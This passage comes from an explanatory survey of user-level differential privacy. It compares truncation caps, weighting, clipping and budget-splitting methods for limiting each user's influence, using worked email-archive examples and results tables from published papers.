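When every user supplies about 100 records, the 90th percentile is almost as good as the best cap. The choice of cap matters much more when contributions vary. The private cap had nearly four times the error of the best cap for 100 words but was still far more accurate than either fixed quantile.

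Liu and colleagues also show how to correct some of the truncation error afterwards without weakening the privacy guarantee. Suppose each user's number of records follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady rate. With a cap of 1, a user who averages λ records before truncation keeps 1 − e^(−λ) on average. If 10,000 users keep 6,321 records in total, solving for λ gives 1, and the corrected total is 10,000. This works best when users have similar rates. If a few people supply most of the data, as in the Enron emails, the corrected total is still too low.

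### Caps for joined tables

Truncation is harder when one row of a result depends on several people. In a social network, for example, a triangle of mutual friends counts toward the cap of each of the three friends. An analyst counting triangles cannot truncate each person's triangles separately, because removing one to satisfy one friend's cap also lowers the other two friends' counts.

*DP-S4S* (Qiu, Xiao and Yang, 2026) uses a standard solution, choosing what to keep for everyone at once. The algorithm gives each triangle a weight between 0 and 1 and maximises the total weight, with the weights of each person's triangles adding up to at most τ. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. In one of the paper's examples, seven people form five triangles, and three of the people belong to three triangles each. With τ = 2, dropping the one triangle those three share satisfies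 everyone's cap and leaves a total of 4.

The total is safe to publish with noise of scale τ/ε. If a person leaves, deleting their triangles lowers the total by at most τ, and the remaining weights still satisfy every condition. If a person joins, the total can't fall, because all the new triangles can have a weight of 0. However, the individual weights may change for many people at once, so this argument would not justify training a model on the rows that the program keeps.

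There are two main ways to deal with the unknown cap. *Computing Local Sensitivities of Counting Queries with Joins* (2020) uses part of ε to select one cap with the sparse vector technique and the rest to compute the answer. R2T, a 2022 method by Dong and colleagues, instead computes an answer for every cap that is a power of two, up to the largest possible contribution. It divides ε among these answers, adds noise to each, and subtracts a margin large enough that all of them are probably below the true answer. It then publishes the highest result.

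R2T does not need to estimate the best cap directly. Its answer is too small at a low cap, because truncation removes a lot, and at a high cap, because the margin is large. The highest answer comes from a cap between these extremes. *DP-PQD* (2023) lists three conditions a truncation method must meet for this to work: the sensitivity at cap τ is at most τ, the truncated answer never exceeds the true one, and the two are equal once the cap is high enough.

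Dividing the budget makes each answer noisier. Qiu and colleagues use the square of the largest possible number of friends as a simple upper limit on the number of triangles one person can belong to. For 1,024 friends, that limit is about a million, which gives 21 candidate caps and leaves each answer less than 5 per cent of ε. Doubling the assumed maximum number of friends adds only two candidates, so an analyst can set it generously with little extra noise. Setting it too low breaks the privacy guarantee. In one network they tested, an assumed maximum of 512 connections would have been invalid because someone had 549.

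R2T is also slow because it solves a separate linear program for each candidate cap. DP-S4S reduces the work by keeping each row of the joined result with a fixed probability q, truncating this smaller sample, and multiplying the answer by 1/q. The cap limits each user's contribution, which random sampling alone would not do.

Sampling also saves some of the privacy budget. Suppose a person has 1,000 rows, the cap is 1,000, and the sampling rate q is 1/64. Only about 16 of those rows are likely to be sampled, so noise designed to hide 1,000 rows protects much more than necessary. The actual privacy loss is about 1/64 of the nominal loss. DP-S4S starts with the highest cap, deducts only the actual loss from the budget, and leaves the rest for the lower caps.

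Qiu and colleagues ran each method 100 times at ε = 1 and averaged the middle 60 results. For a count of two-link paths in a friendship network from the music service Deezer, R2T took 1,855 seconds with an error of 6.30 per cent, while DP-S4S with q = 1/64 took 36.7 seconds with an error of 6.72 per cent. An earlier sampling method, S&E, had more than ten times the error of DP-S4S at that sampling rate. S&E samples people instead of rows, and its noise grows with the number of other people who share rows with any one person.

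The gains are smaller for queries that return several numbers, such as revenue for each country. For these, DP-S4S uses one-fifth of ε to choose the cap and four-fifths for the answers. It tries caps of 1, 2, 4 and so on until truncation affects only a few people. On a standard business database at ε = 4, PMSJA, the existing method without sampling, took more than 10,000 seconds to calculate revenue by country and had an error of 13.9 per cent. DP-S4S took 38 seconds with a quarter of the rows, but its error was 23.5 per cent. Sampling saves little of the privacy budget here, so the noise hardly falls to make up for the smaller sample.

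## How removing records biases the learned model

To choose a cap on records per user, an analyst needs to know how much removing the excess records can distort what the model learns. In *Bounding User Contributions*, Amin and colleagues derive an upper limit on this distortion from simple assumptions about where records come from.

### A model of users and their records

The model generates each of the dataset's n records independently. It picks user u with probability p_u, then draws the record from that user's distribution. A user with p_u = 0.02 therefore supplies about 2 per cent of the records, whether the dataset has a million records or a billion.

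A learning algorithm selects a hypothesis h, such as a spam filter with particular settings, from a class of candidates. A loss between 0 and 1 measures how badly h handles one record. If L_u(h) is the average loss on records from user u, the risk of h is

L(h) = Σ p_u L_u(h),

where the sum runs over all users. This is the average loss on a new record, so someone who writes 2,500 times as many emails as a colleague counts 2,500 times as much.

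In this model, all of a user's records come from the same distribution, so keeping the first τ is as good as keeping a random τ. The analysis therefore covers only the change in the mix of users, not distortions from choices such as keeping only a sender's oldest emails.

### Three sources of error

The paper's main result, Theorem 1, concerns an algorithm that truncates the dataset at τ records per user and then runs a private learning method on the n_τ records left. The method looks for the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on those records, and the privacy noise makes it miss by some amount. Write h_priv for its choice, n_u for the number of records from user u, and n_uτ for the number that user keeps. With probability at least 1 − β,

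L(h_priv) ≤ min L(h) + 2 max |Σ (n_uτ/n_τ − n_u/n) L_u(h)| + O(√(d log(n/β)/n_τ)) + F(τ/n_τ, 1/ε, 3/β).

The minimum and maximum are over all hypotheses in the class, and O(…) leaves out a constant factor. After the lowest achievable risk, the right-hand side has three error terms:

- Truncation bias compares each user's share of the truncated dataset with their share of the original. The factor of 2 is there because truncation can make a poor hypothesis look better than it is and the best one look worse.
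- Finite-sample error comes from learning from n_τ records instead of the whole population. It grows with d, the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class of hypotheses is.
- Privacy noise adds the error F, which depends on the learning method. It grows with τ/n_τ, the largest share of the truncated dataset that one user can hold.

Raising the cap τ retains more records, which reduces the finite-sample error and eventually removes the bias. It also usually raises, and never lowers, the ratio of the cap to the number of retained records, τ/n_τ, so the privacy noise tends to grow.

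### Bounding the bias

The bias term is the difference between two weighted averages of the same per-user losses. User u has weight n_u/n in the original dataset and n_uτ/n_τ in the truncated one. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so any weight that heavy contributors lose goes to lighter ones. If every user has the same average loss, the two weighted averages are equal and truncation causes no bias, however many records it removes. The smaller sample still increases the finite-sample error.

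The bias can be small even when users differ from one another. If a user's average loss is unrelated to how many records they have, the changes in users' weights tend to cancel out. The bias is harmful when heavy contributors differ systematically from everyone else.

Amin and colleagues prove two upper bounds on the weighted difference, before the factor of 2:

√(½ ln(n/n_τ)) and √(2(n/n_τ)V).

V is the largest variance of L_u(h) across users over all hypotheses h, with each user weighted by n_u/n. The bias is at most the smaller of the two bounds.

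The bound that uses only the retained share comes from limiting how much weight can move between users. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, the bias can't exceed the total weight that moves. By Pinsker's inequality, that weight is at most √(½K), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here, K is the average, over the truncated dataset, of the logarithm of each user's new share divided by their old share. No user has more records after truncation than before, so this ratio is at most n/n_τ, and K is at most ln(n/n_τ).

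A more direct argument gives a tighter limit. A user's share falls by n_u/n − n_uτ/n_τ, which is at most (n_u − n_uτ)/n because n_τ is no larger than n. Summing over the users whose share falls shows that the bias is at most 1 − n_τ/n, the proportion of records deleted. Deleting 10 per cent of the records can therefore change a hypothesis's average loss by at most 0.10, whereas the logarithmic formula gives a limit of 0.23.

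The bound that uses V is correctly zero when all users have the same average loss, but it isn't zero when truncation removes nothing. Because the changes in weight add up to zero, subtracting the overall average loss from every L_u(h) leaves the bias unchanged. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality after this subtraction gives a bound of √((n/n_τ − 1)V), which is zero in both cases.

The retained share n_τ/n is easy to calculate. Amin and colleagues suggest that it could guide the choice of cap, although an analyst would need a private estimate of it. V is harder to calculate because it requires every hypothesis's average loss for every user.

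The paper's Corollary 1 combines the theorem with a known private learning method by Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate. If at least a quarter of the records remain, the risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most

2√(1 − n_τ/n) + O(√(d log(n/β)/n_τ)) + O(τ² log²(1/β)/(n_τ²ε²)).

The retained share is roughly the proportion of data that comes from users below the cap. Truncation therefore works well if a low cap leaves most of the data untouched, but badly if a few users supply most of the data. The formula is too loose to predict actual losses. For example, if truncation removes 10 per cent of the records, the bias term alone is 0.63, when the largest possible loss is 1.

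### A worked example

Suppose an archive has 990 light senders with 10 emails each and 10 heavy senders with 1,000 each. Trading is the subject of 20% of the light senders' emails and 80% of the heavy senders'. An analyst wants to know what proportion of all 19,900 emails is about trading. The true proportion is (9,900 × 0.2 + 10,000 × 0.8)/19,900 ≈ 0.502.

The analyst truncates the archive to at most τ records per sender, calculates the proportion and adds Laplace noise. If the retained size n_τ is public, one sender can change the proportion by at most τ/n_τ, so the noise has an average size of τ/(n_τε). We assume truncation leaves each sender's own proportion unchanged.

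| Cap | Emails kept | Heavy senders' share | Proportion before noise | Bias | Noise, ε = 1 | Noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.206 | 0.296 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10,900 | 9% | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.009 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 19,900 | 50% | 0.502 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.503 |

The bias equals the drop in the heavy senders' share multiplied by the gap of 0.6 between the groups. At a cap of 10, their share drops by about 49 percentage points, so the bias is 0.296. The tighter variance bound gives 0.298, while the two bounds in the paper give about 0.59 and 0.60.

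At ε = 1, a cap of 1,000 has by far the lowest sum of bias and noise. At ε = 0.1, a cap of 10 has the lowest sum, 0.306, compared with 0.338 for a cap of 100 and 0.503 for a cap of 1,000.

For caps between 10 and 1,000, raising the cap lowers this sum if the number of capped users times the gap between the groups is more than 1/ε. Here, 10 × 0.6 > 1/ε when ε is above about 0.17. The rule for a published total compares 1/ε with the number of capped users alone. A low cap is more often the right choice for an average, because each capped user counts only as much as their records differ from everyone else's.

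Caps below 10 have no advantage in this archive. A cap of 1 leaves the same mix of senders as a cap of 10, and the noise is the same because τ and n_τ shrink by the same factor. But it discards nine-tenths of the emails that a cap of 10 would keep, which increases the sampling error.

The sum of bias and noise is only an upper bound on the average error, because the noise sometimes offsets the bias. At ε = 0.1, the average error is about 0.296 with a cap of 10 and 0.253 with a cap of 100. Minimising the bound therefore selects the wrong one of these three caps.

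The same arithmetic can lead a learner to choose the wrong model. Suppose spam filter A misclassifies 20 per cent of the light senders' emails and 80 per cent of the heavy senders', while filter B misclassifies 45 per cent of everyone's. Over the whole archive, B is better, with an error rate of 45 per cent to A's 50. After truncation at 10, A's error rate appears to be 21 per cent, so the learner chooses A. This choice raises the overall error rate by only 5 percentage points, but it raises the heavy senders' rate from 45 to 80 per cent and lowers the light senders' from 45 to 20.

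### The cost that more data does not remove

More records normally make a learned model more accurate, but Amin and colleagues argue that with truncation, part of the error remains however large the dataset grows. They call this the "cost of privacy".

In the model, an active user supplies a fixed proportion of the records. If the cap on records per user grows in proportion to the dataset, one user can always hold the same share of it, so the privacy noise never disappears. If the cap grows more slowly, the noise can disappear, but more and more users reach the cap. Eventually the truncated dataset looks as if these users all contributed equally. The bias then remains unless the users are alike or their differences cancel out.

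Amin and colleagues illustrate this by simulating populations in which the j-th most active user supplies records in proportion to 1/j^(1+α), for α = 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. A larger α concentrates more of the data in a few users. At α = 0.50, the most active user supplies about 38 per cent of the records. For each population and cap, they averaged the share of records retained over 100 simulated datasets, then used that average to calculate the sum of the bias bound and the privacy noise at ε = 1.

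The lowest value of this sum was well above zero for all four populations, and the cap that achieved it truncated only 2 to 8 users. The rule for totals is similar, since the best cap there also affects only a few users at ordinary values of ε. But the simulations evaluate the bound instead of training models, so they don't show how much accuracy a real model would lose or whether the same cap would be best for it.

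The conclusion also depends on whether the additional data comes from existing senders or new ones. Suppose each sender in the example archive writes 100 times as many emails. To avoid bias, the cap has to rise from 1,000 to 100,000, and the noise at ε = 1 is still 0.050. If the archive instead gains 100 times as many senders of the same two kinds, the cap can stay at 1,000 and the noise falls to 0.0005. The loss of utility from privacy therefore persists when an organisation collects more data from the same people, but may fade when it recruits new users.

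### Whether the cost is unavoidable

Theorem 1 gives an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that the error must be large. Amin and colleagues suspect that no method can eliminate this error in general, but they leave the question open.

The worst case is unavoidable when estimating an average. Suppose one user supplies a proportion p of all records, and their values are either all 0 or all 1. The true averages in these two cases differ by p. Switching between the cases takes two steps between neighbouring datasets, removing the user's data and adding the alternative, so the probability of any output can change by a factor of at most e^(2ε).

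Let q be the probability that a private algorithm comes within p/2 of the true average in the case where it does worse. In either case, the algorithm gives a correct output with probability at least q and, by DP, an output that would be correct in the other case with probability at least e^(−2ε)q. No output can be within p/2 of both averages, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and q is at most 1/(1 + e^(−2ε)). At ε = 1 this limit is about 0.88, so in at least one of the two cases the algorithm is off by p/2 or more at least about 12 per cent of the time. This bound doesn't depend on the number of records and applies to every algorithm that satisfies DP with δ = 0, whether or not it truncates.

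This worst case assumes that the heavy user's data could be anything. If users resemble one another, an algorithm can use other users' data to learn what a heavy user's records probably look like, and the argument no longer applies.

In *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, Rameshwar and Tandon (2025) calculate the smallest worst-case error for a broad family of methods that drop records or clip their values. They define this error as the largest bias any dataset could produce plus the average noise. They assume the number of records per user is public and only the values are private.

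Their best method bases the limit on the most each user could contribute in total, which is the user's number of records times the largest possible value. It sets the limit at the ⌈2d/ε⌉-th largest of these totals, where d is now the number of values in each record. For the example archive at ε = 1, the limit is the second-largest total, 1,000, so the method clips nothing and has a worst-case error of 0.050. At ε = 0.1, the limit is the 20th-largest total, 10, and the worst-case error is 0.254.

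These errors depend only on each user's share of the records, so they stay the same if everyone writes 100 times as much. Within this family of methods, privacy therefore increases error in the worst case. The formula also shows why this increase matters more for larger outputs. If each record held 100 values that added up to at most 1, the method would use the 200th-largest total, and the best limit would be 10 even at ε = 1.

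### The average record or the average user

All these calculations treat the average record as the correct target. An analyst may instead want to describe the average sender. Across the 1,000 senders in the example archive, the average proportion of emails about trading is (990 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8)/1,000 = 0.206. Truncation at 10 gives exactly this figure, so it has no bias for the average sender. Keeping all the emails overstates the figure by 0.296.

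Medical statisticians face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals to a treatment. Lee, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Saturation in G*, distinguish the effect on the average patient from the effect at the average hospital. They suggest that the average patient may be the better target for outcomes such as mortality and quality of life, and the average hospital for outcomes that reflect how hospitals behave. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) explains that, for a difference in means, the two targets differ only if the treatment effect varies with hospital size.

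Lee and colleagues also warn that, when effects vary with size, a common type of regression gives hospitals weights that match neither target. An intermediate cap has the same problem. At a cap of 100, the example gives 0.255, which matches neither the average over emails (0.502) nor the average over senders (0.206).

*Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) develops statistical tests for whether outcomes or treatment effects depend on cluster size. Before choosing a cap, an analyst could adapt these tests to check whether heavy contributors differ from other users, although running them on private data would use some of the privacy budget.

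The right target depends on what the model is for. A company that wants its keyboard to suggest the right word as often as possible cares about the average record, because heavy typists see most of the suggestions, but one that wants the keyboard to work equally well for each customer cares about the average user. Cummings, Feldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* that the standard objective in federated learning, which trains models across many people's devices, weights all users equally.

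For the average user, additional records from the same person soon become less useful. Cummings and colleagues model each user as having a personal rate, such as how often they accept a suggested word. The rates vary across the population with mean p and variance σ². If an analyst estimates p from one randomly chosen user with k records, the variance of that estimate is

p(1 − p)/k + (1 − 1/k)σ².

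With p = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the variance of a user's average is 0.25 for one record, 0.034 for ten and 0.012 for 100. It never falls below σ² = 0.01, because users differ from one another no matter how many records each contributes. An estimate that uses at most 1/σ² records per user, or 100 here, is about as accurate as the best estimate without privacy, so a cap near that level loses little accuracy.

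Cummings and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, a private estimate can be as accurate as this, apart from logarithmic factors. One condition limits how unequal the contributions can be. In the version where record counts are public, the largest count can be at most about nε/log n times the median, where n is here the number of users. For the roughly 18,000 senders in the Enron emails at ε = 1, that limit is about 1,850 times the median, but the largest count is actually about 2,500 times the median.

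The result also assumes that the amount of data a person has is unrelated to its content. Cummings and colleagues call this assumption crucial but unlikely to hold in some settings, such as when people who write more also write differently. If amount and content are related, they say the best approach is to learn separately from users with different amounts of data. The result is therefore consistent with privacy reducing utility, because it sets a different target and excludes the kind of difference between users that makes truncation harmful.

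Losing heavy users' records isn't always acceptable, even when the target is the average user. In *Practical Considerations*, Amin and colleagues point out that caps cut off the tail of a distribution, which may be its most anomalous or interesting part. For example, an analyst who capped records while looking for automated accounts would discard much of the evidence.

### Measured effects on heavy and light users

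*Private Alternating Least Squares* (2021) separates the effect of truncation from that of noise in a film recommendation system. The experiment used 10 million MovieLens ratings from about 70,000 users and set aside 80 per cent of them for training. A cap of 50 ratings per user keeps at most 44 per cent of the training ratings. The experiment measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error of predicted ratings, on a scale from half a star to five stars.

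Without privacy noise, truncation raised the error from 0.785 to 0.812. Adding noise for user-level privacy at ε = 10 then raised it to 0.870 with a random selection of ratings. Truncation caused almost a third of the total increase, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the smaller sample from that of the changed mix of users.

Truncation also changed which films the model learned from. The most popular 20 per cent of films already had more than 85 per cent of the ratings, and light users mostly rate popular films. The correlation between the number of ratings a user gives and the number a film receives was −0.243. Keeping the same number of ratings from each heavy user gave light users more weight, which skewed the data further towards popular films. *It's My Data Too* found that truncation can skew the selection in other ways when a record has several owners.

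The paper's remedy is to estimate privately how many ratings each film has, set aside the rarest films, and keep each user's ratings of the least-rated films that remain. This reduced the private model's error from 0.870 to 0.854. It made little difference when no noise was added, which suggests that it helps mainly by giving less popular films enough ratings to outweigh the noise.

Those figures are averages over all ratings, so they don't show whether heavy or light users lost more. *Fairness-aware Differentially Private Collaborative Filtering* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) compares the most active 20 per cent of users with the rest, using recommendation models trained on data from the online marketplace Etsy and on Amazon reviews. The table shows results for BPR-MF, one of the paper's two models. The scores measure how well the top ten recommendations match items the user chose, with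 100 as a perfect score.

| Data | Active, no privacy | Active, ε = 1 | Less active, no privacy | Less active, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy, home and living | 15.17 | 14.44 | 10.73 | 9.15 |
| Etsy, craft supplies | 16.51 | 15.75 | 11.72 | 10.00 |
| Amazon, groceries | 14.24 | 13.57 | 9.80 | 8.12 |
| Amazon, beauty | 13.66 | 13.16 | 9.63 | 8.22 |

Privacy lowered active users' scores by 4 to 5 per cent and less active users' scores by 15 to 17 per cent, widening an existing gap. Yang and colleagues reduced the gap by reordering the recommendations after training and by clipping the gradients for users and items separately. On the home and living data, this raised the less active users' score from 9.15 to 9.87 but lowered the active users' score from 14.44 to 13.55.

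This experiment used record-level DP without a cap on each user's records, so the losses come from gradient clipping and noise. Truncation shifts the training data towards light users, but clipping and noise cause those users the largest losses. A system that uses all three could therefore favour light or heavy users, and which group it favours may depend on the cap.

Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, tested four types of recommendation model on MovieLens ratings and Yelp reviews, grouping users by whether they preferred popular items, niche items or a mixture. With DP-SGD at ε of about 1, a neural network model lost less than 10 per cent of its accuracy. Two simpler models lost more, especially for users with niche tastes. We can't tell from these groups who gains or loses from a cap on records per user, because someone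 who likes obscure films may have rated 20 of them or 2,000.

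## Keeping every record but reducing its influence

Truncation gives a heavy contributor's surplus records no influence. An algorithm can also limit a person's total influence by keeping all their records and making each one count for less.

### Smaller weights for heavy contributors

Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy*, begin with estimating an average. They assume that all records come independently from the same distribution, with variance σ², and that values lie between 0 and B. Their algorithm computes a weighted sum of the records, with weights that sum to 1, and adds Laplace noise.

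Let c_i be the weight of record i, and let W be the largest total weight that any one user's records have. Changing all of a user's values can move the weighted average by at most BW, so noise of scale BW/ε protects every user. The variance of the published average is

σ² Σ c_i² + 2(BW/ε)².

The first term is sampling variance and the second is the variance of the privacy noise. For a given total weight per user, the first term is smallest when each user's records share that weight equally. Across users, it is smallest when total weight is proportional to the number of records, except that nobody can exceed W. The best weight for each record of a user with n_u records is therefore

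min(τ, n_u) / (n_u Σ min(τ, n_v)),

where the sum runs over all users v. The number τ acts as a soft cap. At τ = 10, someone with 100 records keeps all of them, but each has a tenth of the weight of a record from someone with ten or fewer. The analyst only has to find the value of τ that gives the lowest variance.

The sum in that formula equals n_τ, the number of records that truncation at τ would retain. This makes the two methods easy to compare:

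- Truncation: (σ²/n_τ²) Σ min(τ, n_u) + 2(Bτ/(εn_τ))²
- Weighting: (σ²/n_τ²) Σ min(τ, n_u)²/n_u + 2(Bτ/(εn_τ))²

Truncation and weighting add the same noise and have the same sampling variance from users at or below the cap, but they differ for users above it. With a cap of 10, a user with 100 records adds 10 to the sum that determines sampling variance under truncation, but only 10²/100 = 1 under weighting. The contribution is ten times smaller because an average of 100 records has a tenth of the variance of an average of 10.

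### How much an average improves

The overall gain from weighting depends on the share of the total weight that belongs to users above the cap. In the example archive of 990 light and 10 heavy senders, the heavy senders have 1 per cent of the total weight at a cap of 10, so weighting lowers the sampling variance by only about 1 per cent.

The gain is larger when many people exceed the cap. Suppose 100 people supply one yes-or-no answer each, another 100 supply 100 each, and yes and no are equally likely. At ε ≈ 0.28, the best cap is one answer per person, which deletes 9,900 of the 10,100 answers.

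| Method | Sampling variance | Noise variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.00002 | 0.00245 | 0.00248 |
| Truncation at 1 | 0.00125 | 0.00063 | 0.00188 |
| Weighting with τ = 1 | 0.00063 | 0.00063 | 0.00126 |

Truncation has 1.49 times the variance of weighting here. Epasto and colleagues prove that this ratio approaches 1.5 in some datasets and never exceeds 4. Typical error scales with the square root of variance, so for an average over similar users, the error under truncation is at most twice the error under weighting.

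Weighting does not reduce truncation bias. A user's total weight, min(τ, n_u)/n_τ, is exactly the share of the dataset they would have after truncation. In the example archive, where heavy senders write about trading far more often than light ones, both methods give an average of 0.206 at τ = 10, although the true proportion is 0.502. Epasto and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that all users' records come from the same distribution. Weighting does avoid the distortion that can result from a poor selection rule, such as keeping only a sender's oldest emails.

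The method also assumes that everyone's record count is public. The weights depend on n_τ, so a change in one person's count changes the weight of every record in the dataset. *On Improving the Composition Privacy Loss in Differential Privacy* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2024) gives examples where public counts are realistic. For instance, a city's bus routes are fixed in advance, so anyone can work out how many readings each bus supplies, even if its speeds are private.

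The number of emails somebody sends is harder to treat as public. An analyst who wants to hide the counts can fix τ in advance and publish noisy versions of the undivided weighted total and of n_τ, using half of ε for each. One user changes the total by at most Bτ and n_τ by at most τ. Dividing the noisy total by the noisy n_τ gives the average, but with more noise.

### Training on weighted records

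Epasto and colleagues also train models by minimising a weighted average of the losses instead of an unweighted one. Their algorithm sums each user's weighted losses and treats the total as the loss from a single record, so an existing record-level privacy method can protect whole users.

Their theorem limits how far the expected risk of the resulting model exceeds the lowest achievable risk. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

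LR√d · √(W²/ε² + Σ c_i²).

Here d is the number of parameters, R is the greatest length the vector of parameters can have, and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the parameters change. The second square root contains the same two quantities as the variance of an average, so the best weights have the same form, although the best τ may differ. The factor of 4 also applies here, but inside the square root, so the best limit for truncation is at most twice the best limit for weighting.

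The theorem applies to convex losses, for which any local minimum is also a global minimum. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but neural networks generally don't. The comparison is also between guaranteed limits, so the models themselves may differ by more or less than those limits.

### Where weights help much more

A cap treats all records alike, even if some are more informative than others. This matters in linear regression, which predicts a label, such as a patient's rating of a drug, from a set of features. Epasto and colleagues study a setting in which only the labels are private. Because the features are public, the algorithm can examine them freely and give each record a separate weight for each coefficient of the model. Finding the best weights is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it efficiently.

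The paper proves that truncation can be worse than this method by any factor. In the example behind the proof, a model has two coefficients, and each record affects only one of them. The labels contain no random error, so the only variance is from privacy noise. With the example's size parameter set to 100, the data are as follows:

- For the first coefficient, 10,000 people have 100 records each with a feature value of 1, and one person has a single record with a value of 100.
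- For the second coefficient, 10,000 people have one record each and one person has 100 records, all with a feature value of 1.

Ordinary regression gives the extreme record 100 times the weight of any other record for the first coefficient. Diluting that record requires a high cap, so that many records from everyone else are kept. The second coefficient requires a low cap, because one person has so many of the records. The best compromise is a cap of about 10, which leaves the most influential person with a total weight of about 0.001. Using separate weights for each coefficient reduces this to about 0.0001. Noise variance grows with the square of that weight, so truncation has about 100 times the noise variance of separate weights. This ratio grows without limit as the example is enlarged.

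Epasto and colleagues also tested the method on 3,107 drug reviews from 502 users and 3,452 news items from 297 users. The most records from any one user was 63 in the drug reviews and 878 in the news items. The table gives the average squared error of the predictions over ten runs.

| Data | ε | Weighting | Truncation, best cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews | 1 | 3.1 | 24.8 | 95.4 |
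| Drug reviews | 2 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 25.2 |
| Drug reviews | 3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| News | 1 | 1,696 | 96,344 | 4,862,671 |
| News | 2 | 440 | 24,110 | 1,201,569 |
| News | 3 | 166 | 10,648 | 550,989 |

At ε = 1, truncation has 8 times the error of weighting on the drug reviews and 57 times on the news data. The method with the lower error isn't necessarily useful, though. The news labels range from 0 to 71, so always predicting 35.5 gives a squared error of at most 1,260, and weighting does worse than that at ε = 1. The drug ratings range from 1 to 10, so always predicting 5.5 gives a squared error of at most 20.25. On these reviews, weighting produces a useful model at ε = 1 and truncation does not.

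The experiment used the best cap for truncation and treated the variance of the labels as public for weighting, though a real analyst would know neither. Weighting's advantage may also depend on keeping the features public. When Epasto and colleagues protect whole records, as in the training method above, the guaranteed gain is small.

### Weights for users who differ

Cummings and colleagues, who estimate the rate of the average user, choose weights that allow for differences between people. Let σ_i² be the variance of user i's own average, which falls as the user supplies more records. Each user's total weight is proportional to

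min(1/σ_i², T/σ_i),

where T limits the influence of the most reliable users. Without privacy, the best weight would be 1/σ_i².

The limit on a user's weight rises as their average becomes more reliable, because the method also clips each average. It first makes a rough private estimate of the overall rate, using one record from each user in the tenth with the fewest records. It then clips every other user's average to an interval around that estimate. The interval is narrower for people with more records, since their averages should be closer to the overall rate. An average that can change only a little needs less noise to hide it, so it can have more weight. If people hardly differ, someone with 100 times as many records as another user can have up to ten times the weight for the same amount of noise.

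Reducing records' influence can greatly lower the noise needed when contributions are very unequal. Suppose the largest contributor among a million users has a million records, the second has half as many, the third a third as many, and so on. The largest contributor has about 7 per cent of the data, so a plain average at ε = 1 needs noise of about 0.07. The method of Cummings and colleagues adds noise of the order of 1/√(n log n) for n users, or about 0.0003 before constant factors. This example assumes that users' rates differ very little.

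These weights do not correct truncation bias either, because the method assumes that the amount of data people supply is unrelated to its content.

### Pulling values towards the middle

Rameshwar and Tandon make no assumption about how the data arise. Their rule keeps every record but clips its value to a range, which is narrower for users with more records. If values lie between 0 and U, and T is the most one user is allowed to move the total, the rule clips the values of a user with n_u records to an interval of width T/n_u centred on U/2. When T/n_u is at least U, the values stay the same.

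In the example archive, an email has the value 1 if it is about trading and 0 if it isn't. At ε = 0.1, the limit T is 10. The light senders' values don't change, but each of a heavy sender's 1,000 emails counts as 0.495 or 0.505. Changing all 1,000 emails can therefore move the total by at most 10, the same as for a light sender.

Centring the interval on U/2 limits the worst-case bias. Deleting a record without changing the denominator counts it as zero, which can be wrong by as much as U, whereas counting it as U/2 can be wrong by at most U/2. At ε = 0.1, the worst-case error is 0.503 when the analyst keeps ten emails from each heavy sender and counts the rest as zero, and 0.254 with clipping.

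Rameshwar and Tandon prove that this rule has the lowest worst-case error among methods that divide by the original number of records. They first show that intervals centred on U/2 are best, which leaves only T to choose. When each record holds a single number, lowering T by one unit reduces the noise in the total by 1/ε and adds half a unit of bias for each user above the limit. These effects balance when about 2/ε users are above the limit. For a published total, the balance is at 1/ε users because each one adds a full unit of bias.

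This advantage doesn't depend on keeping every record. If an analyst left ten of a heavy sender's emails unchanged, deleted the other 990 and counted each deleted email as 0.5, the worst-case error would also be 0.254 by the paper's error formula.

The midpoint can also introduce a bias that ordinary truncation avoids. The table compares two versions of the archive at ε = 0.1, before noise is added. Truncation keeps ten emails per sender and averages only those.

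| Heavy senders' emails about trading | True proportion | Truncation at 10 | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, against 20% for light senders | 0.502 | 0.206 | 0.352 |
| 20%, the same as light senders | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.349 |

Clipping halves the bias when the heavy senders differ from other users, but it creates a bias of 0.149 when they don't. It pulls half of the archive towards 0.5 in both cases. Truncation or weighting is therefore better when an analyst has good reason to think that users are alike, and clipping is useful when they may differ.

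Rameshwar and Tandon also measured average errors on simulated bus speeds between 0 and 65 km/h. In one test with 127 users, who had between 1 and 64 records each, their rule had a much lower error than adding noise to the plain average. A version of the method of Amin and colleagues, which limits each user's total, had a slightly higher error than the noisy plain average because it used half of ε to estimate the limit. Rameshwar and Tandon's rule doesn't need this estimate because it treats record counts as public.

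The test data favoured the new rule in another way. The simulated speeds were symmetric or nearly symmetric around the middle of the range, so pulling them towards the middle did little harm on average. Before clipping, the experiment also replaced each user's values with that user's average, which already tends to be near the middle. The paper didn't test the rule against deleting records.

### Dividing the privacy budget among a user's records

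A training algorithm can also protect some records more strongly than others. In *User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning*, Kaiser, Eigenmann and colleagues (2025) use this to give every patient the same overall guarantee. Their method divides each patient's privacy budget among that patient's records. At ε = 8, a patient with one X-ray has the full 8 for that image, while a patient with four has 2 for each. Group privacy then gives both patients a guarantee of ε = 8. The method divides δ in a similar way.

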